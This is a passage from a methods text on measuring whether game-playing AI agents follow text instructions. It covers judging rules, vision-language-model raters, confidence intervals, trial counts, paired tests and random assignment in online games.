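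The judges marked a trial as a failure if the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. Some of the expert human players failed for this reason. One such failure was opening the starship's menu before carrying out the instruction "recharge the mining beam".

Abi Raad and colleagues call human rating their slowest and most expensive method. That is a serious drawback with hundreds of long tasks, but same-state trials are short. Five people who each watch fifty ten-second trials spend about 42 minutes in total, so cost is a weak reason to avoid human raters here.

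### Counting every outcome in Minecraft

Lifshitz and colleagues measured the same outcomes under many different prompts. They ran ten trials of two and a half minutes for each prompt and used the same ten random worlds every time. The average amounts of dirt collected were:

| Prompt | Dirt collected |
|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 |
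| "get dirt" | 9.2 |
| A longer prompt with five phrases about digging and collecting dirt | 26.7 |

The agent collects much less dirt when the prompt asks for something else, so a habit of digging doesn't fully explain the 9.2 blocks it collects under "get dirt". Some tasks also overlap, since digging a hole produces dirt, so the 3.9 blocks in the table's third row are partly a side effect of following the instruction to dig.

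The size of the effect depends on the comparison. With a relevant instruction, Lifshitz and colleagues' agent collected 75 times as much dirt as VPT, the Minecraft agent it was based on, which takes no instructions. Compared with "dig as far as possible", the agent collected only about 2.4 times as much dirt when told "get dirt", and about 7 times as much with the long prompt. The ratios between competing prompts better measure how precisely a person can steer the agent.

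The off-target counts also showed that the agent collected less of an item than VPT did when the prompt had nothing to do with that item. The text was therefore drawing the agent away from its default behaviour as well as towards the requested item, which success rates would not have shown.

Many activities, such as swimming or looking at the sky, leave nothing in the inventory to count. For these, Lifshitz and colleagues used MineCLIP, a model trained on Minecraft videos and their captions. It turns a 16-frame clip or a sentence into a vector, and vectors for matching clips and sentences should point in similar directions. The score for a trial is

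d = minₜ [1 − cos(g, vₜ)],

where g is the vector for the goal, vₜ is the vector for the clip at time t, and cos equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way. A small d means that at some moment the trial looked like the goal. Because the formula keeps only the best moment, a brief glimpse of water could produce a good score for swimming.

The researchers calculated the distance d for 11 goals under each of 11 prompts. When the prompts were short example clips, the matching prompt gave the smallest distance for all but two goals. The exceptions were confusions between digging and getting dirt and between swimming and going underwater. When the researchers watched the same videos and scored them by hand, they found three exceptions: leaves and wood, swimming and exploring, and going underwater and swimming. Only the last also appeared in the MineCLIP results, so the similarity score reflected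 the general pattern but was unreliable for identifying particular mistakes.

This use of MineCLIP is also circular. The agent receives its goals as MineCLIP vectors, so training may have taught it to produce scenes that get high MineCLIP scores, whether or not a person would say it had done the task.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can watch a trial and answer questions about it, so it is far more flexible than a similarity score. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is a Minecraft benchmark that uses GPT-4o in this way. GPT-4o first writes criteria for the task, then scores one frame in every thirty against them. The 2025 version compares GPT-4o's judgments with those of 20 expert players.

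The comparison used 236 pairs of videos for which the players had picked a clear winner. GPT-4o's average F1 score for picking the same winner was 84.0 out of 100, against 34.6 for MineCLIP. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 62 on crafting, where small details matter, to 100 on exploration and survival. Zheng and colleagues also report 91.5% agreement with people, but that figure is an average F1 score over six qualities, including creativity and efficiency, and it leaves out the pairs that people found hard to call. When GPT-4o rated task progress in single videos, its ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the players' ratings, close to the 0.83 between the players themselves. On a sample of 30 videos, GPT-4o was about 8 times cheaper and 5 times faster than people.

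*PlaySuite* (October 2026) reports a newer test of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a judge. Six people and the model rated progress in 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale. The model was within one level of a human rating in 90.4% of comparisons, and two people were within one level of each other in 93.0%. This standard is lenient, because a judge that always answered "minimal progress" would meet it whenever the human rating was "none", "minimal" or "partial", and agents in this benchmark mostly score in that range. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, met the standard in only 77.3% of comparisons, so testers need to validate the particular judge they use.

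*PlaySuite*'s judging method is well suited to same-state tests. Its judge model lists visible events, such as entering a new area, and when they happened, rather than rating the play. Fixed rules then convert the events into a level. A tester could use the same method to check whether the player picked up the shotgun and whether the player reached the door, but would need to sample frames more often. At *PlaySuite*'s one frame per second, a five-second trial yields about five images, and a button press could fall between two of them.

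Code is still more accurate than a vision-language model when it can check the same fact. *SWE-Game* (2026), which tests games written by coding agents, compared the two on 1,200 statements about the games that people had labelled as correct or defective. Executable checks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on correct and on defective statements) of 92.6%, while a vision-language model watching video reached about 78.4%.

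Judges can also be biased in one direction. The model judge in *OSCAR* (2026), a robotics paper, matched the human label on 78 of 100 video clips. It wrongly passed only about 10% of failures but missed about a third of successes. Let p be the true rate of an outcome, s the judge's chance of recording it when it happened, and f the chance of recording it when it didn't. The recorded rate is

r = s·p + f·(1 − p),

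and the recorded difference between two instructions is

r₁ − r₂ = (s − f)(p₁ − p₂).

With *OSCAR*'s figures, s − f is 0.66 − 0.10 = 0.56. If the agent actually reaches the door in 80% of trials under one instruction and 20% under the other, the judge will record about 55% and 21%. The measured effect is only slightly more than half the true one, but the judge doesn't create an effect where none exists, as long as s and f are the same under both instructions.

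Some judging errors come from what is visible on screen. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, a model judge wrongly passed steps when another window hid the real state, and wrongly failed steps when the goal appeared only briefly. A first-person game has the same problem whenever the player turns away from a door or a switch. Recording the trial from a second viewpoint, if the game allows it, would help.

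Developers also use such judges as a training signal. In *SIMA 2*, a Gemini model scores each video from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and the agent trains on the results. After several rounds in the game ASKA, the agent scored above 50 on every task in a fixed set. But the scores came from the same model used in training, so the agent may partly have learnt what that model rewards. A separate run provides better evidence. People gave the instructions, and an agent trained in this way built a shelter within an hour, which was further than the original agent got.

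### One trial under three rules

Suppose an agent starts from the Doom checkpoint with the instruction "proceed to the red-cross door". It picks up the shotgun after three seconds and reaches the door after eight, within a ten-second limit. Three reasonable rules give three different results:

- If the agent only has to reach the door within the limit, the trial is a success.
- If any irrelevant action before the door counts as a failure, as it did for SIMA's judges, the trial is a failure.
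- If the tester records every outcome, the trial adds one to the shotgun column and one to the door column, with the times.

The lenient rule rewards an agent that visits everything in the room. The strict rule penalises habits that may have nothing to do with the text, such as grabbing any weapon in sight before setting off. Two invented agents show how much both rules can hide:

| Agent | Instruction | Shotgun picked up | Door reached |
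|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shotgun | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| A | Door | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| B | Shotgun | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| B | Door | 5/5 | 5/5 |

Both agents always take the shotgun first. Agent A then goes to the door only if the instruction mentions it, while agent B always goes there. Under the lenient rule, both agents score 5/5 on both instructions. Under the strict rule, both score 5/5 on the shotgun and 0/5 on the door. The door column distinguishes agent A, which uses the text, from agent B, which ignores it, but neither success rate does.

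Ending each trial at the first outcome would also hide the difference, since every trial would end at the shotgun. It is better to let trials run to the time limit and save the order and time of each event, so that the tester can apply either rule afterwards.

### What SIMA 2 changed

The evaluation suite in *SIMA 2* has many more tasks than the 2024 version, and its scoring is stricter in three ways. One change is to text-based checks, which in the earlier suite could register success as soon as the right words appeared. Now the words must stay on the screen for several seconds, where that makes sense for the task. This helps distinguish an agent that was looking for a particular menu, and should stop there, from one that flicks through every menu and opens the right one only briefly.

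Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent may take after carrying out the instruction. Agent B in the example above would fail such a task, because it continues to the door after picking up the shotgun as instructed. The limit also matters in practice, because a person who wants to give a second instruction needs the agent to be ready for it.

The third change is a large increase in tasks with several instructions in a row. The agent receives each instruction after completing the previous one, and the trial counts as a success only if the agent completes them all. If an agent has a 70% chance of completing each instruction, independent of the others, it has a 34% chance of completing three in a row.

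The original SIMA agent scored lower on this suite than on the old one, which the team attributes to the harder evaluation. Success rates published in 2024 therefore can't be compared with those published in 2025. However, the team ran both agents on the new suite, and SIMA 2 succeeded roughly twice as often as the original.

Part of that improvement may come from learning when to stop. SIMA 2's training data included examples in which the agent stays still after finishing a task, which helps it stay within the limit on later actions. Stopping is useful, but an agent could respond well to "go to the door" and still fail because it keeps moving after it arrives.

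A low score on the suite can also reflect poor control of the game. Gemini models without gameplay training succeeded at only 3.2% (Flash-Lite) and 7.0% (Pro) of the automatically scored tasks. These models can presumably understand an instruction like "open the map", so they probably failed mostly because they couldn't carry out the instructions.

### Time limits and human players

The SIMA 2 team had experienced players attempt the same tasks under the same time limits as the agent. The players often ran out of time, both for the reasons described earlier and because they couldn't operate menus as quickly as the agent. The team therefore also reports human scores without the limits, as an approximate upper bound. Removing the limits raised human scores substantially in combat, where a deer that escapes can turn a quick task into a long chase.

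People and agents also failed in different ways. People were more likely to run out of time, while agents tended to explore badly. The team therefore warns against reading too much into direct comparisons. If a person and an agent both score 60%, a longer time limit might raise the person's score a lot and the agent's hardly at all.

A human baseline also depends on the players' experience. For two games that SIMA 2 had not trained on, the team recruited people who had never played them and counted only their first attempts, because players learnt the basics within two or three tasks. These newcomers succeeded in about 32% of sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks. Such a baseline means little unless the testers report how well the players knew the game and how long they had.

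The time limit in a same-state test should be long enough for the agent to reach either target, but too short for it to come across one by wandering. A sensible starting point is to time a person playing from the checkpoint to each target and allow somewhat more than the longer time. The tester should fix the limit before seeing the agent's results.

### Hiding the instruction from raters

A rater who knows that the agent was supposed to reach the door may give it credit for stopping just short. This breaks the condition that made the biased judge harmless, because the rate of false credit now depends on the instruction. Suppose an agent ignores text and reaches the door in 30% of trials. Raters recognise every real success, but they also record 20% of the failures as successes when they know the instruction was "door" and 5% when they know it was "shotgun". They will record the door in 44%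 of trials under the first instruction and about 34% under the second, a difference of about ten percentage points that comes entirely from the raters.

Published studies usually hide information other than the instruction from judges. SIMA's judges didn't know when they were rating a human player, and *PlaySuite*'s annotators didn't know which model was playing. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a robotics benchmark, people described each robot's attempt in words before choosing the better one, which encourages them to look first at what happened, but they could still read the instruction. *OSCAR*'s model judge could read it too.

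In a same-state test, raters can do the first stage without seeing the instruction. They watch the trials in random order and mark which events on a fixed list occurred and when. A program then compares their answers with the instructions. The list should define each event, for example by stating whether the player has to touch the door or only stand in front of it. A model judge should get the same video and list.

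The tester should also remove anything in the video that reveals the instruction, such as a display of the prompt or the agent's messages about its task. SIMA 2 describes its plans in text as it plays, and a message such as "I found a campfire" both reveals the task and suggests that the agent has completed it. If the scoring rule penalises irrelevant actions, the raters will need the instruction to decide which actions were irrelevant, but they can do this in a second pass, after the tester has locked the list of events.

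## How many trials and how many scenes

A prompt-by-outcome table contains counts from a limited number of trials, so a difference between two rows may be due to chance. The tester wants to estimate the true effect of changing the instruction,

Δ = P(y | l₁, s) − P(y | l₂, s),

where y is an outcome, s is the starting state, and l₁ and l₂ are two instructions. How sure a tester can be that Δ isn't zero depends on the number of trials as well as the size of the effect.

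### What five trials can show

An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true probabilities that are reasonably compatible with a count. An agent that picks up the shotgun 48% of the time, for example, will do so in five trials out of five with a probability of 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%. That is the conventional cut-off, so the interval for 5/5 starts at 48%. The intervals for the counts in the Doom and Quake tests are:

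| Count | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0/5 | 0% to 52% |
| 1/5 | 1% to 72% |
| 2/5 | 5% to 85% |
| 5/5 | 48% to 100% |

These ranges shrink slowly as trials are added. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, even 20 successes in 20 trials leave a lower limit of 83% on the success rate. *RoboLab* (2026), a robot simulation benchmark, gives an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way for ten trials when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task.

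Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the counts is unlikely to be chance, so it is better to test the difference directly with Fisher's exact test. In the Doom scene, Yue and colleagues recorded five pickups in five trials under the shotgun instruction and one in five under the door instruction, which makes six pickups in ten trials. If the choice of instruction made no difference, those six pickups would be equally likely to fall on any of the 210 possible sets of six trials. In five of these sets, all the shotgun trials and one door trial have pickups, and in another five the pattern is reversed. The p-value, which is the probability of a split this uneven if the instruction made no difference, is therefore 10/210, or 0.048.

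The table shows the test results for three of their comparisons, with an approximate 95% interval (Newcombe's method) for each difference in percentage points.

| Outcome | Instructions compared | Counts | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shotgun picked up | Shotgun and door | 5/5 and 1/5 | +80 | +19 to +96 | 0.048 |
| Button pressed | Button and none | 2/5 and 0/5 | +40 | −12 to +77 | 0.44 |
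| Door reached | Door and none | 2/5 and 1/5 | +20 | −31 to +60 | 1.0 |

The interval for the door instruction's effect runs from a large decrease to a large increase, so we can learn almost nothing about the effect from five trials per condition. The p-value of 1.0 doesn't mean that the instruction has no effect.

Of the three, only the shotgun result supports Yue and colleagues' claim of "clear evidence", and it is somewhat stronger than its p-value of 0.048 suggests, because Fisher's test is conservative with small samples. With five trials per instruction, a difference is significant at the 5% level only if the counts differ by at least four, and an agent that ignored the text would produce such a gap in at most about 2% of comparisons. The agent also picked up the shotgun in only one of five trials without text. Combining those trials with the door trials gives 5/5 against 2/10, with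 a p-value of 0.007, but this evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks because the comparison was chosen after seeing the counts.

The test is so strict that five trials will also miss most real effects. If an instruction raised the rate of an outcome from 20% to 80%, five trials per condition would show a significant difference only 38% of the time. In the Quake maze, the largest model succeeded in one of five runs without text and four of five with it, which gives a p-value of 0.21, although the other three models improved too.

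### How many trials to run

The number of trials should depend on the smallest effect that the tester wants to be able to detect. Testers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the effect is that large, the test will find it 80% of the time. For two true rates p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, the approximate number of trials per instruction is

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

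| True rates under the two instructions | Trials per instruction |
|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 10 |
| 40% and 0% | 15 |
| 40% and 20% | 82 |
| 70% and 60% | 356 |

The figure of 356 also appears in *Physical AI*. Fisher's test needs slightly more trials than the formula gives, for example about 91 to distinguish a 40% rate from a 20% rate.

The table shows that a test needs far fewer trials when the default rate is low. If the agent never presses the button without being told to, about 15 trials per condition are enough to detect a rate of 40%. If it already presses the button 20% of the time, the tester needs more than five times as many. At ten seconds each, 164 trials still take only 27 minutes of play, so there is little reason to stop at five trials in a game like Doom. Testing takes much longer in commercial games that need minutes to load.

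Running a few trials, checking the p-value and continuing only if it is just above 0.05 makes a false positive more likely, because each extra check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Sequential tests allow repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for robot comparisons with 10 to 50 trials. It needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods for the same accuracy and power.

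Scoring partial progress, such as the number of buttons pressed in the Quake maze, can further reduce the number of trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a sequential method that compares average progress and stops when the evidence is sufficient. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that sequential comparisons with partial credit have reduced testing by up to 70% compared with fixed-size tests.

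### One scene or many

Repeating a trial from one checkpoint averages out the agent's random choices, but the map, the objects and the camera angle stay the same. More trials make the estimate of Δ in that scene more precise but don't measure Δ in other scenes. For example, a thousand more trials with the drinks cans would not have shown that the same robot made little use of "left" and "right" when it faced three cups.

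To estimate the average effect over many scenes, a tester has to decide how to divide a fixed number of trials. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give a formula for benchmark questions that also works for scenes:

variance of the average = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT).

n is the number of scenes and T is the number of trials per instruction in each scene. The between-scene variance σ_b² measures how much the true effect differs from scene to scene. The within-scene variance σ_w² measures how much the result varies when each instruction is run once from the same scene. If the total nT is fixed, the second term is fixed too, so only using more scenes can reduce the variance.

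*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves the same result for coding tasks. For a given number of runs, using a new variant of the task each time gives the most precise estimate of the average.

As an example, suppose a tester can afford 100 trials per instruction, the true effect has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between scenes, and σ_w² is 0.4. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

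| Scenes | Trials per instruction in each | Error in the average effect | Error in one scene's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 31 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 9 | 28 |
| 100 | 1 | 7 | 63 |

Moving from one scene to ten brings most of the benefit, but the last column shows that the tester can no longer conclude much about any particular scene.

The ratio of the two variances has only a modest effect on the benefit of using more questions with fewer runs each. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 questions with four runs each give a 68% lower standard error than ten questions with 40 runs each, assuming that σ_b² is five times σ_w². The ratios they measured in experiments with AI agents were lower, between about 0.4 and 3.4, but even at 0.4 the standard error would be about 61% lower.

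These calculations treat a new scene as free. In practice, someone has to find a state with two suitable targets, check that the agent can reach both and set up the scoring. If preparing a scene costs C times as much as running one trial under each instruction, the best number of repeats is about

T = √(C · σ_w²/σ_b²).

If a scene takes half an hour to prepare and a pair of trials takes 30 seconds, C is 60. With the variances in the table, T is about 16. Testing a second agent on existing scenes takes much less setup, which favours preparing more scenes.

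Abi Raad and colleagues ran one episode per video-game task with each of three separately trained copies of SIMA, and calculated confidence intervals from the variation across tasks and copies. Their evaluation had 1,485 tasks in seven environments, so the averages are informative, but the result for any single video-game task is very unreliable because it comes from only three episodes. The Doom test has five trials per condition in one scene, which is too few to measure the effect there precisely and can't show how the agent behaves elsewhere. A tester who wants to know how reliably a person can steer an agent would want a test as broad as the SIMA evaluation, with at least two competing instructions in every scene.

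A test can also repeat only the tasks whose scores vary most. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, uses all 42 tasks of a benchmark. It runs the 23 tasks whose scores varied most in eight earlier rounds on four fixed layouts each, and the other 19 on one. This takes 111 episodes, and the overall score varies less than with three runs of every task, which would take 126. Every task has the same weight in the final score, so the extra runs don't distort the average.

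Trials from the same scene tend to succeed or fail together, so ten trials in each of ten scenes don't count as 100 independent trials. *LEAF* (2026), a robotics benchmark with three versions of each of its 40 tasks, accounts for this with a permutation test that keeps the versions of a task together. For a same-state test, the tester would calculate the difference between the two instructions in each scene, then randomly keep or reverse the sign of each scene's difference, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the average difference is at least as large as the real one, in either direction. With five scenes, it can't fall below 2/32, or 0.063, even if the instruction works in all five, so a tester needs at least six scenes to reach the usual 5% threshold.

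### Comparing prompts in pairs

Running both instructions from each scene also creates pairs, which can make a comparison more precise. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) used a paired design to test Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options and never writes text. Jev attempted 250 missions, each under two prompts, in BabyAI-Text, a small grid world described in sentences. A typical mission is to go to a grey ball. The original prompt only listed the possible actions, while the longer one also explained them and advised against repeating an action that changes nothing. Because the mission was the same under both prompts, the experiment measured whether the longer prompt helped, not whether Jev could switch goals.

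Jev completed 25.6% of the missions with the longer prompt and 20.8% with the original. The paired results are:

| | Completed with original prompt | Failed with original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed with longer prompt** | 40 | 24 |
| **Failed with longer prompt** | 12 | 174 |

In 214 missions, the result was the same under both prompts, so those missions don't favour either one. McNemar's test uses only the 36 that differ. If the prompts were equally good, each of these missions would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. A split of 24 to 12 or more uneven has a probability of 0.065, so the result is suggestive but falls short of the 5% threshold, as Deußer and colleagues acknowledge. An approximate version of the test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for comparing two agents on the same tasks, gives almost the same answer:

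χ² = (|24 − 12| − 1)² / (24 + 12) = 3.36, or p ≈ 0.067.

If the tester had ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two unrelated sets of missions, the p-value would have been about 0.2. Pairing helps because some missions are easy for Jev and others are nearly impossible. Comparing each mission with itself removes that variation and cuts the standard error of the difference from 3.8 to 2.4 percentage points.

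The benefit of pairing depends on how often the two results in a pair differ. To tell a rate of 40% from one of 20% with 80% power, a tester needs about 84 pairs if the results within a pair are unrelated, which is no better than an unpaired test. If the results differ in only 30% of pairs, 57 pairs are enough.

In a test with competing goals, such as reaching a door and getting a shotgun, the tester would record under each instruction whether the agent reached the door. A scene where the agent reached the door only when told to would count as evidence that it follows instructions, and a scene where it reached the door only when told to get the shotgun would count as evidence against. Testers can pair trials this way only if they can return the game to each scene. Otherwise, they have to assign instructions at random over varying starts.

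In the Doom scene, the five trials under one instruction have no natural pairing with the five under the other, unless the tester runs them in pairs that share a random seed. Fisher's test is therefore the right choice.

### Choosing scenes and prompts afterwards

The Jev results also show how much a tester could change the conclusion by selecting scenes after the experiment. There were 50 missions of each type:

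| Mission type | Original prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 50% | 50% |
| Pick up an object | 26% | 44% |
| Pick up, then go to | 18% | 28% |
| Open a door | 8% | 2% |
| Put one object next to another | 2% | 4% |

Deußer and colleagues report results for all five mission types. The overall gain was 4.8 percentage points, and most of it came from the pick-up missions, which gained 18 points. The door missions lost six points, so reporting either type alone would have given a very different picture.

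The same problem arises when a study has many scenes with few trials in each. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* tests 432 combinations of task, model and agent software, each with 20 runs on the original code and 20 on altered versions. The 95% interval for the difference between original and altered code excludes zero in only 14 combinations. Up to about 22 intervals could exclude zero by chance even if the alterations had no effect in any combination, so the 14 results are weak evidence about those particular tasks. The paper sensibly bases its claims on averages.

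Trying many prompts creates false positives in a similar way. If 20 instructions have no effect and each independent comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Selecting the best wording also inflates its score. If ten wordings of an instruction all work 40% of the time and the tester runs five trials of each, there is a 60% chance that at least one will score 4/5 or better.

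Holm's correction, which *LEAF* uses for its comparisons between models, limits the false positives. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. For the three Doom and Quake comparisons tested above, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.017, so the shotgun result, at 0.048, would not be significant. With five trials per instruction, the lowest p-value that Fisher's test can produce is 0.008, for 5/5 against 0/5. A tester who makes seven or more comparisons with that many trials can't get a significant result after the correction, however well the agent follows instructions.

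Repeating the shotgun comparison with 20 trials per instruction would take less than seven minutes of play and would probably settle the question. Before starting, the tester should write down the scenes, the exact prompts, the outcomes and the number of trials, then publish the count in every cell. Readers can check the Doom and Quake results only because Yue and colleagues published their counts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, found that only 70 of 113 papers stated how many real trials their main result was based on.

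## When the game cannot be reset

The tests so far all begin from a state that the tester can reload, but many popular games don't allow this. Restoring exactly the same state is hard even in commercial games with save files, as Abi Raad and colleagues warn, and online games make it harder. Without recorded frames or a copy of the game, the tester can choose an instruction at random at whatever point play has reached, change the instruction during play, or return to a similar place.

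### Why some games don't allow a reset

Other players are the most obvious obstacle to resetting a game. In Be a Shark, a multiplayer game on Roblox, players eat smaller sharks and avoid larger ones. A tester cannot put the same players back in the same places by loading a saved file. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) describes an agent that played Hearthstone Battlegrounds, a competitive card game, on the public ladder and climbed into its server's top 100. Ladders generally match players of similar rating, so an agent that climbs meets stronger opponents later in a test than at the start. Abi Raad and colleagues avoided such problems by testing only single-player play.

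Some games also keep the player's progress on the company's servers. In Genshin Impact, an online open-world game, once the agent opens a treasure chest, it is normally gone from that account for good. To repeat the trial, the tester needs another account on which the chest is still closed.

Fixed save points limit the choice of scene. League of Legends, a team battle game, is an extreme case because players can't save a match at all. To test an instruction in the twentieth minute, somebody has to play the first nineteen minutes again, and those minutes will go differently.

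Updates change the game itself. For *Lumine*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing Genshin Impact from March to May 2025, while the game went through three versions. Online games usually require everyone to run the latest version, so a tester can't go back to an old one to check a result. *Build, Don't Play* therefore limits its findings to "one game and one patch".

A game that loads slowly can still be reset, but resetting it for every trial can take too long. In the earlier example, 164 ten-second trials took 27 minutes. If each trial also needed three minutes of loading, they would take almost nine hours. Running many copies of the game at once would help, but Abi Raad and colleagues point out that each copy of a commercial game needs a graphics processor, so they can't run hundreds.

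### What this meant for Pixels2Play

These obstacles shaped the January 2026 evaluation of Pixels2Play. Yue and colleagues tested each model in Doom, Quake and two Roblox multiplayer games, Be a Shark and Hypershot. For Doom and Quake, they chose three checkpoints per game and ran the model three times from each, which produced 18 videos. Each model had 20 videos in total, which leaves one for each Roblox game.

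Human evaluators, who didn't know which model they were watching, counted problems such as hitting walls, shooting into the air and standing idle. Yue and colleagues left the Roblox games out of their detailed table of these scores because the online environments are "dynamic and cannot be reliably controlled across runs".

The agent played all four games without text. The researchers tested instruction following only in the Quake maze described earlier, because they could reliably start from the same checkpoint there. The January test therefore measured the effect of text in only one of the 44 games and test environments in the training data. In October 2025, Yue and colleagues tested the effect of text in two games, Doom and Quake, and judged play in most others by watching videos.

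Text might steer the agent better or worse on Roblox than in Quake. Players in the same part of an open arena do many different things, so labels should be more informative about their actions there than in a maze with one sensible route. But a moving target that fights back is harder to reach than a button on a wall. The researchers also had training text for the Roblox games, and their prompt for the labelling model included examples such as "avoid the big shark".

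### Fixed starting conditions in Genshin Impact

Tan and colleagues controlled some of the starting conditions in an online game without a true reset. They trained Lumine, a seven-billion-parameter agent, on recorded play in Genshin Impact and tested it on 141 tasks with written instructions. For tasks in the region it had trained on, the player had the same four characters, at level 20 with default weapons. For tasks in two unfamiliar regions, the same characters were at level 40 with suitable equipment. Each trial began at a predefined location, and people judged the result. Most tasks had five runs.

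This fixes the player's strength and position, which matter most for whether a task is feasible, but other conditions, such as weather and light, can still vary.

In one experiment, the researchers gave the agent two versions of an instruction from the same starting state. The short version named the goal, and the detailed version also explained how to reach it. For example, the short version was "collect iron ore", and the detailed version was to hit the ore and pick up what falls.

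| Goal | Success with short instruction | Success with detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Anemoculus in the air | 20% | 100% |
| Anemoculus on the water | 0% | 20% |
| Iron ore | 40% | 100% |
| Chest behind a wind barrier | 40% | 80% |

With five runs per task for each prompt, total successes across the four tasks rise from 5 in 20 trials to 15 in 20. The version of Lumine in this experiment sees only the current frame, so it had no memory of earlier trials to clear. The rise is good evidence that the text affected the agent's behaviour, but these tasks were presented as examples of low-scoring ones, and low scores tend to rise somewhat on a second attempt by luck alone. As in PokeGym, both prompts have the same goal, so the experiment doesn't test whether text can steer the agent towards a different one.

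The benchmark's other tasks vary in how well they test instruction following. The combat tasks all share one instruction, to defeat the monsters ahead and open the chest. An agent that attacks whatever it sees and then opens any chest would pass without using the text. Training on instructions doubled Lumine's success rate on the simple combat tasks. Tan and colleagues noticed that the agent now looked for the chest after the fight, which it had often failed to do before, but it could have learnt this as a habit without following the text.

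The conversation tasks are more informative because each names one character, and in the harder ones other characters stand nearby. Lumine usually found the right person, though it sometimes approached the wrong one even when the correct name was clearly visible. Asking for each bystander in turn from the same spot would make this a proper test with competing instructions.

### Drawing the instruction at random

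Random assignment accepts that every trial starts differently and relies on chance to even out the differences. Take Be a Shark, with two instructions modelled on examples in the labelling prompt of Yue and colleagues: "eat the small shark" and "dash to the gold lightning-bolt boost". The test could run as follows:

1. Let the agent play without text until a time chosen in advance.
2. Check that a smaller shark and a boost are both within reach, and save a screenshot.
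3. Toss a coin to choose the instruction, and give it to the agent.
4. Record whether the agent eats the shark and whether it reaches the boost in the next ten seconds.
5. Remove the instruction and let the agent play on until its memory no longer contains it.

The tester has to check that the starting state is usable before tossing the coin that picks the instruction. A tester who decides only after a failed trial that the shark was too far away will discard more failures under one instruction than under the other, and the two groups will no longer have the same mix of starting states.

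Let q(s) be how often situation s comes up. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on the situation, the expected difference between the two groups is

Σₛ q(s) · [P(y | l₁, s) − P(y | l₂, s)],

the average effect of changing the instruction over all the situations in the test.

Like an imperfect reset, random assignment adds noise. Suppose the agent by default eats the shark in 90% of trials from half the starts, where the shark is right in front of it, and in 10% from the other half. Across all starts the rate is 50%, so the variance of a single outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within either kind of start, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The number of trials needed to detect a small effect is proportional to the variance, so random assignment across both kinds of start needs 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8 times as many trials as a test using just one kind. To detect a difference of ten percentage points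 with 80% power, the tester would need about 390 trials per instruction instead of 140.

The tester can recover much of this by sorting the starts. If screenshots taken before the coin toss show which kind each start was, comparing the instructions within each kind brings the variance back to 0.09. Imperfect sorting also helps. If the tester sorts 90% of each kind correctly, the variance within a group is about 0.15, and the test needs about 1.6 times as many trials as one with a true reset.

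Trials from one match also share the same opponents, so they aren't independent. A permutation test deals with this if the tester keeps the recorded outcomes and repeats only the coin tosses in software. If the agent ignores text, the match would have gone the same way however the coins landed, so the observed difference in outcomes between prompts should be typical of the differences produced by the simulated tosses.

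Random assignment needs more trials, but its result covers the situations that occur in ordinary play. A same-state test in the Doom scene measures the effect of text in one room that the researchers picked. Random assignment over an hour of Be a Shark measures the average effect over that hour, including moments nobody would choose for a test, such as when a larger shark is chasing the agent. That average is more useful to someone who wants to know how well they can steer an agent in ordinary play.

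The average depends on the agent as well as the game, because an agent's habits determine where it ends up. If one agent stays in open water and another hides near the edge, their scores differ partly because they face different situations. A tester who wants to compare agents should report the effect separately for each type of situation.

In an open world, two fixed instructions will rarely both be feasible at a random moment. For some of the training tasks in *SIMA 2*, the team placed people in random game states, asked them to explore nearby and suggest several tasks, and kept those that a person could complete within a time limit. An evaluation could adapt this method by having someone propose two such tasks at each start and letting the coin toss decide which one the agent receives. The tester would then compare how often the agent completes a task when asked to do it and when asked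 to do the other one.

### Changing the instruction during play

A tester can also change the instruction partway through a session and compare the agent's behaviour before and after. This needs no reset or reload, and the same agent faces the same opponents on the same map throughout. But a simple before-and-after comparison can easily overstate or understate the instruction's effect.

Carry-over from the old instruction makes the agent look less responsive than it is. This carry-over can stay in memory for ten seconds in Pixels2Play and up to four in Lumine, whose longest history is 20 frames at five frames a second. The tester can remove the old instruction, wait until the history has emptied, and then give the new one. But waiting doesn't return the agent to where it was, so an agent that has spent a minute chasing sharks may be far from the nearest boost.

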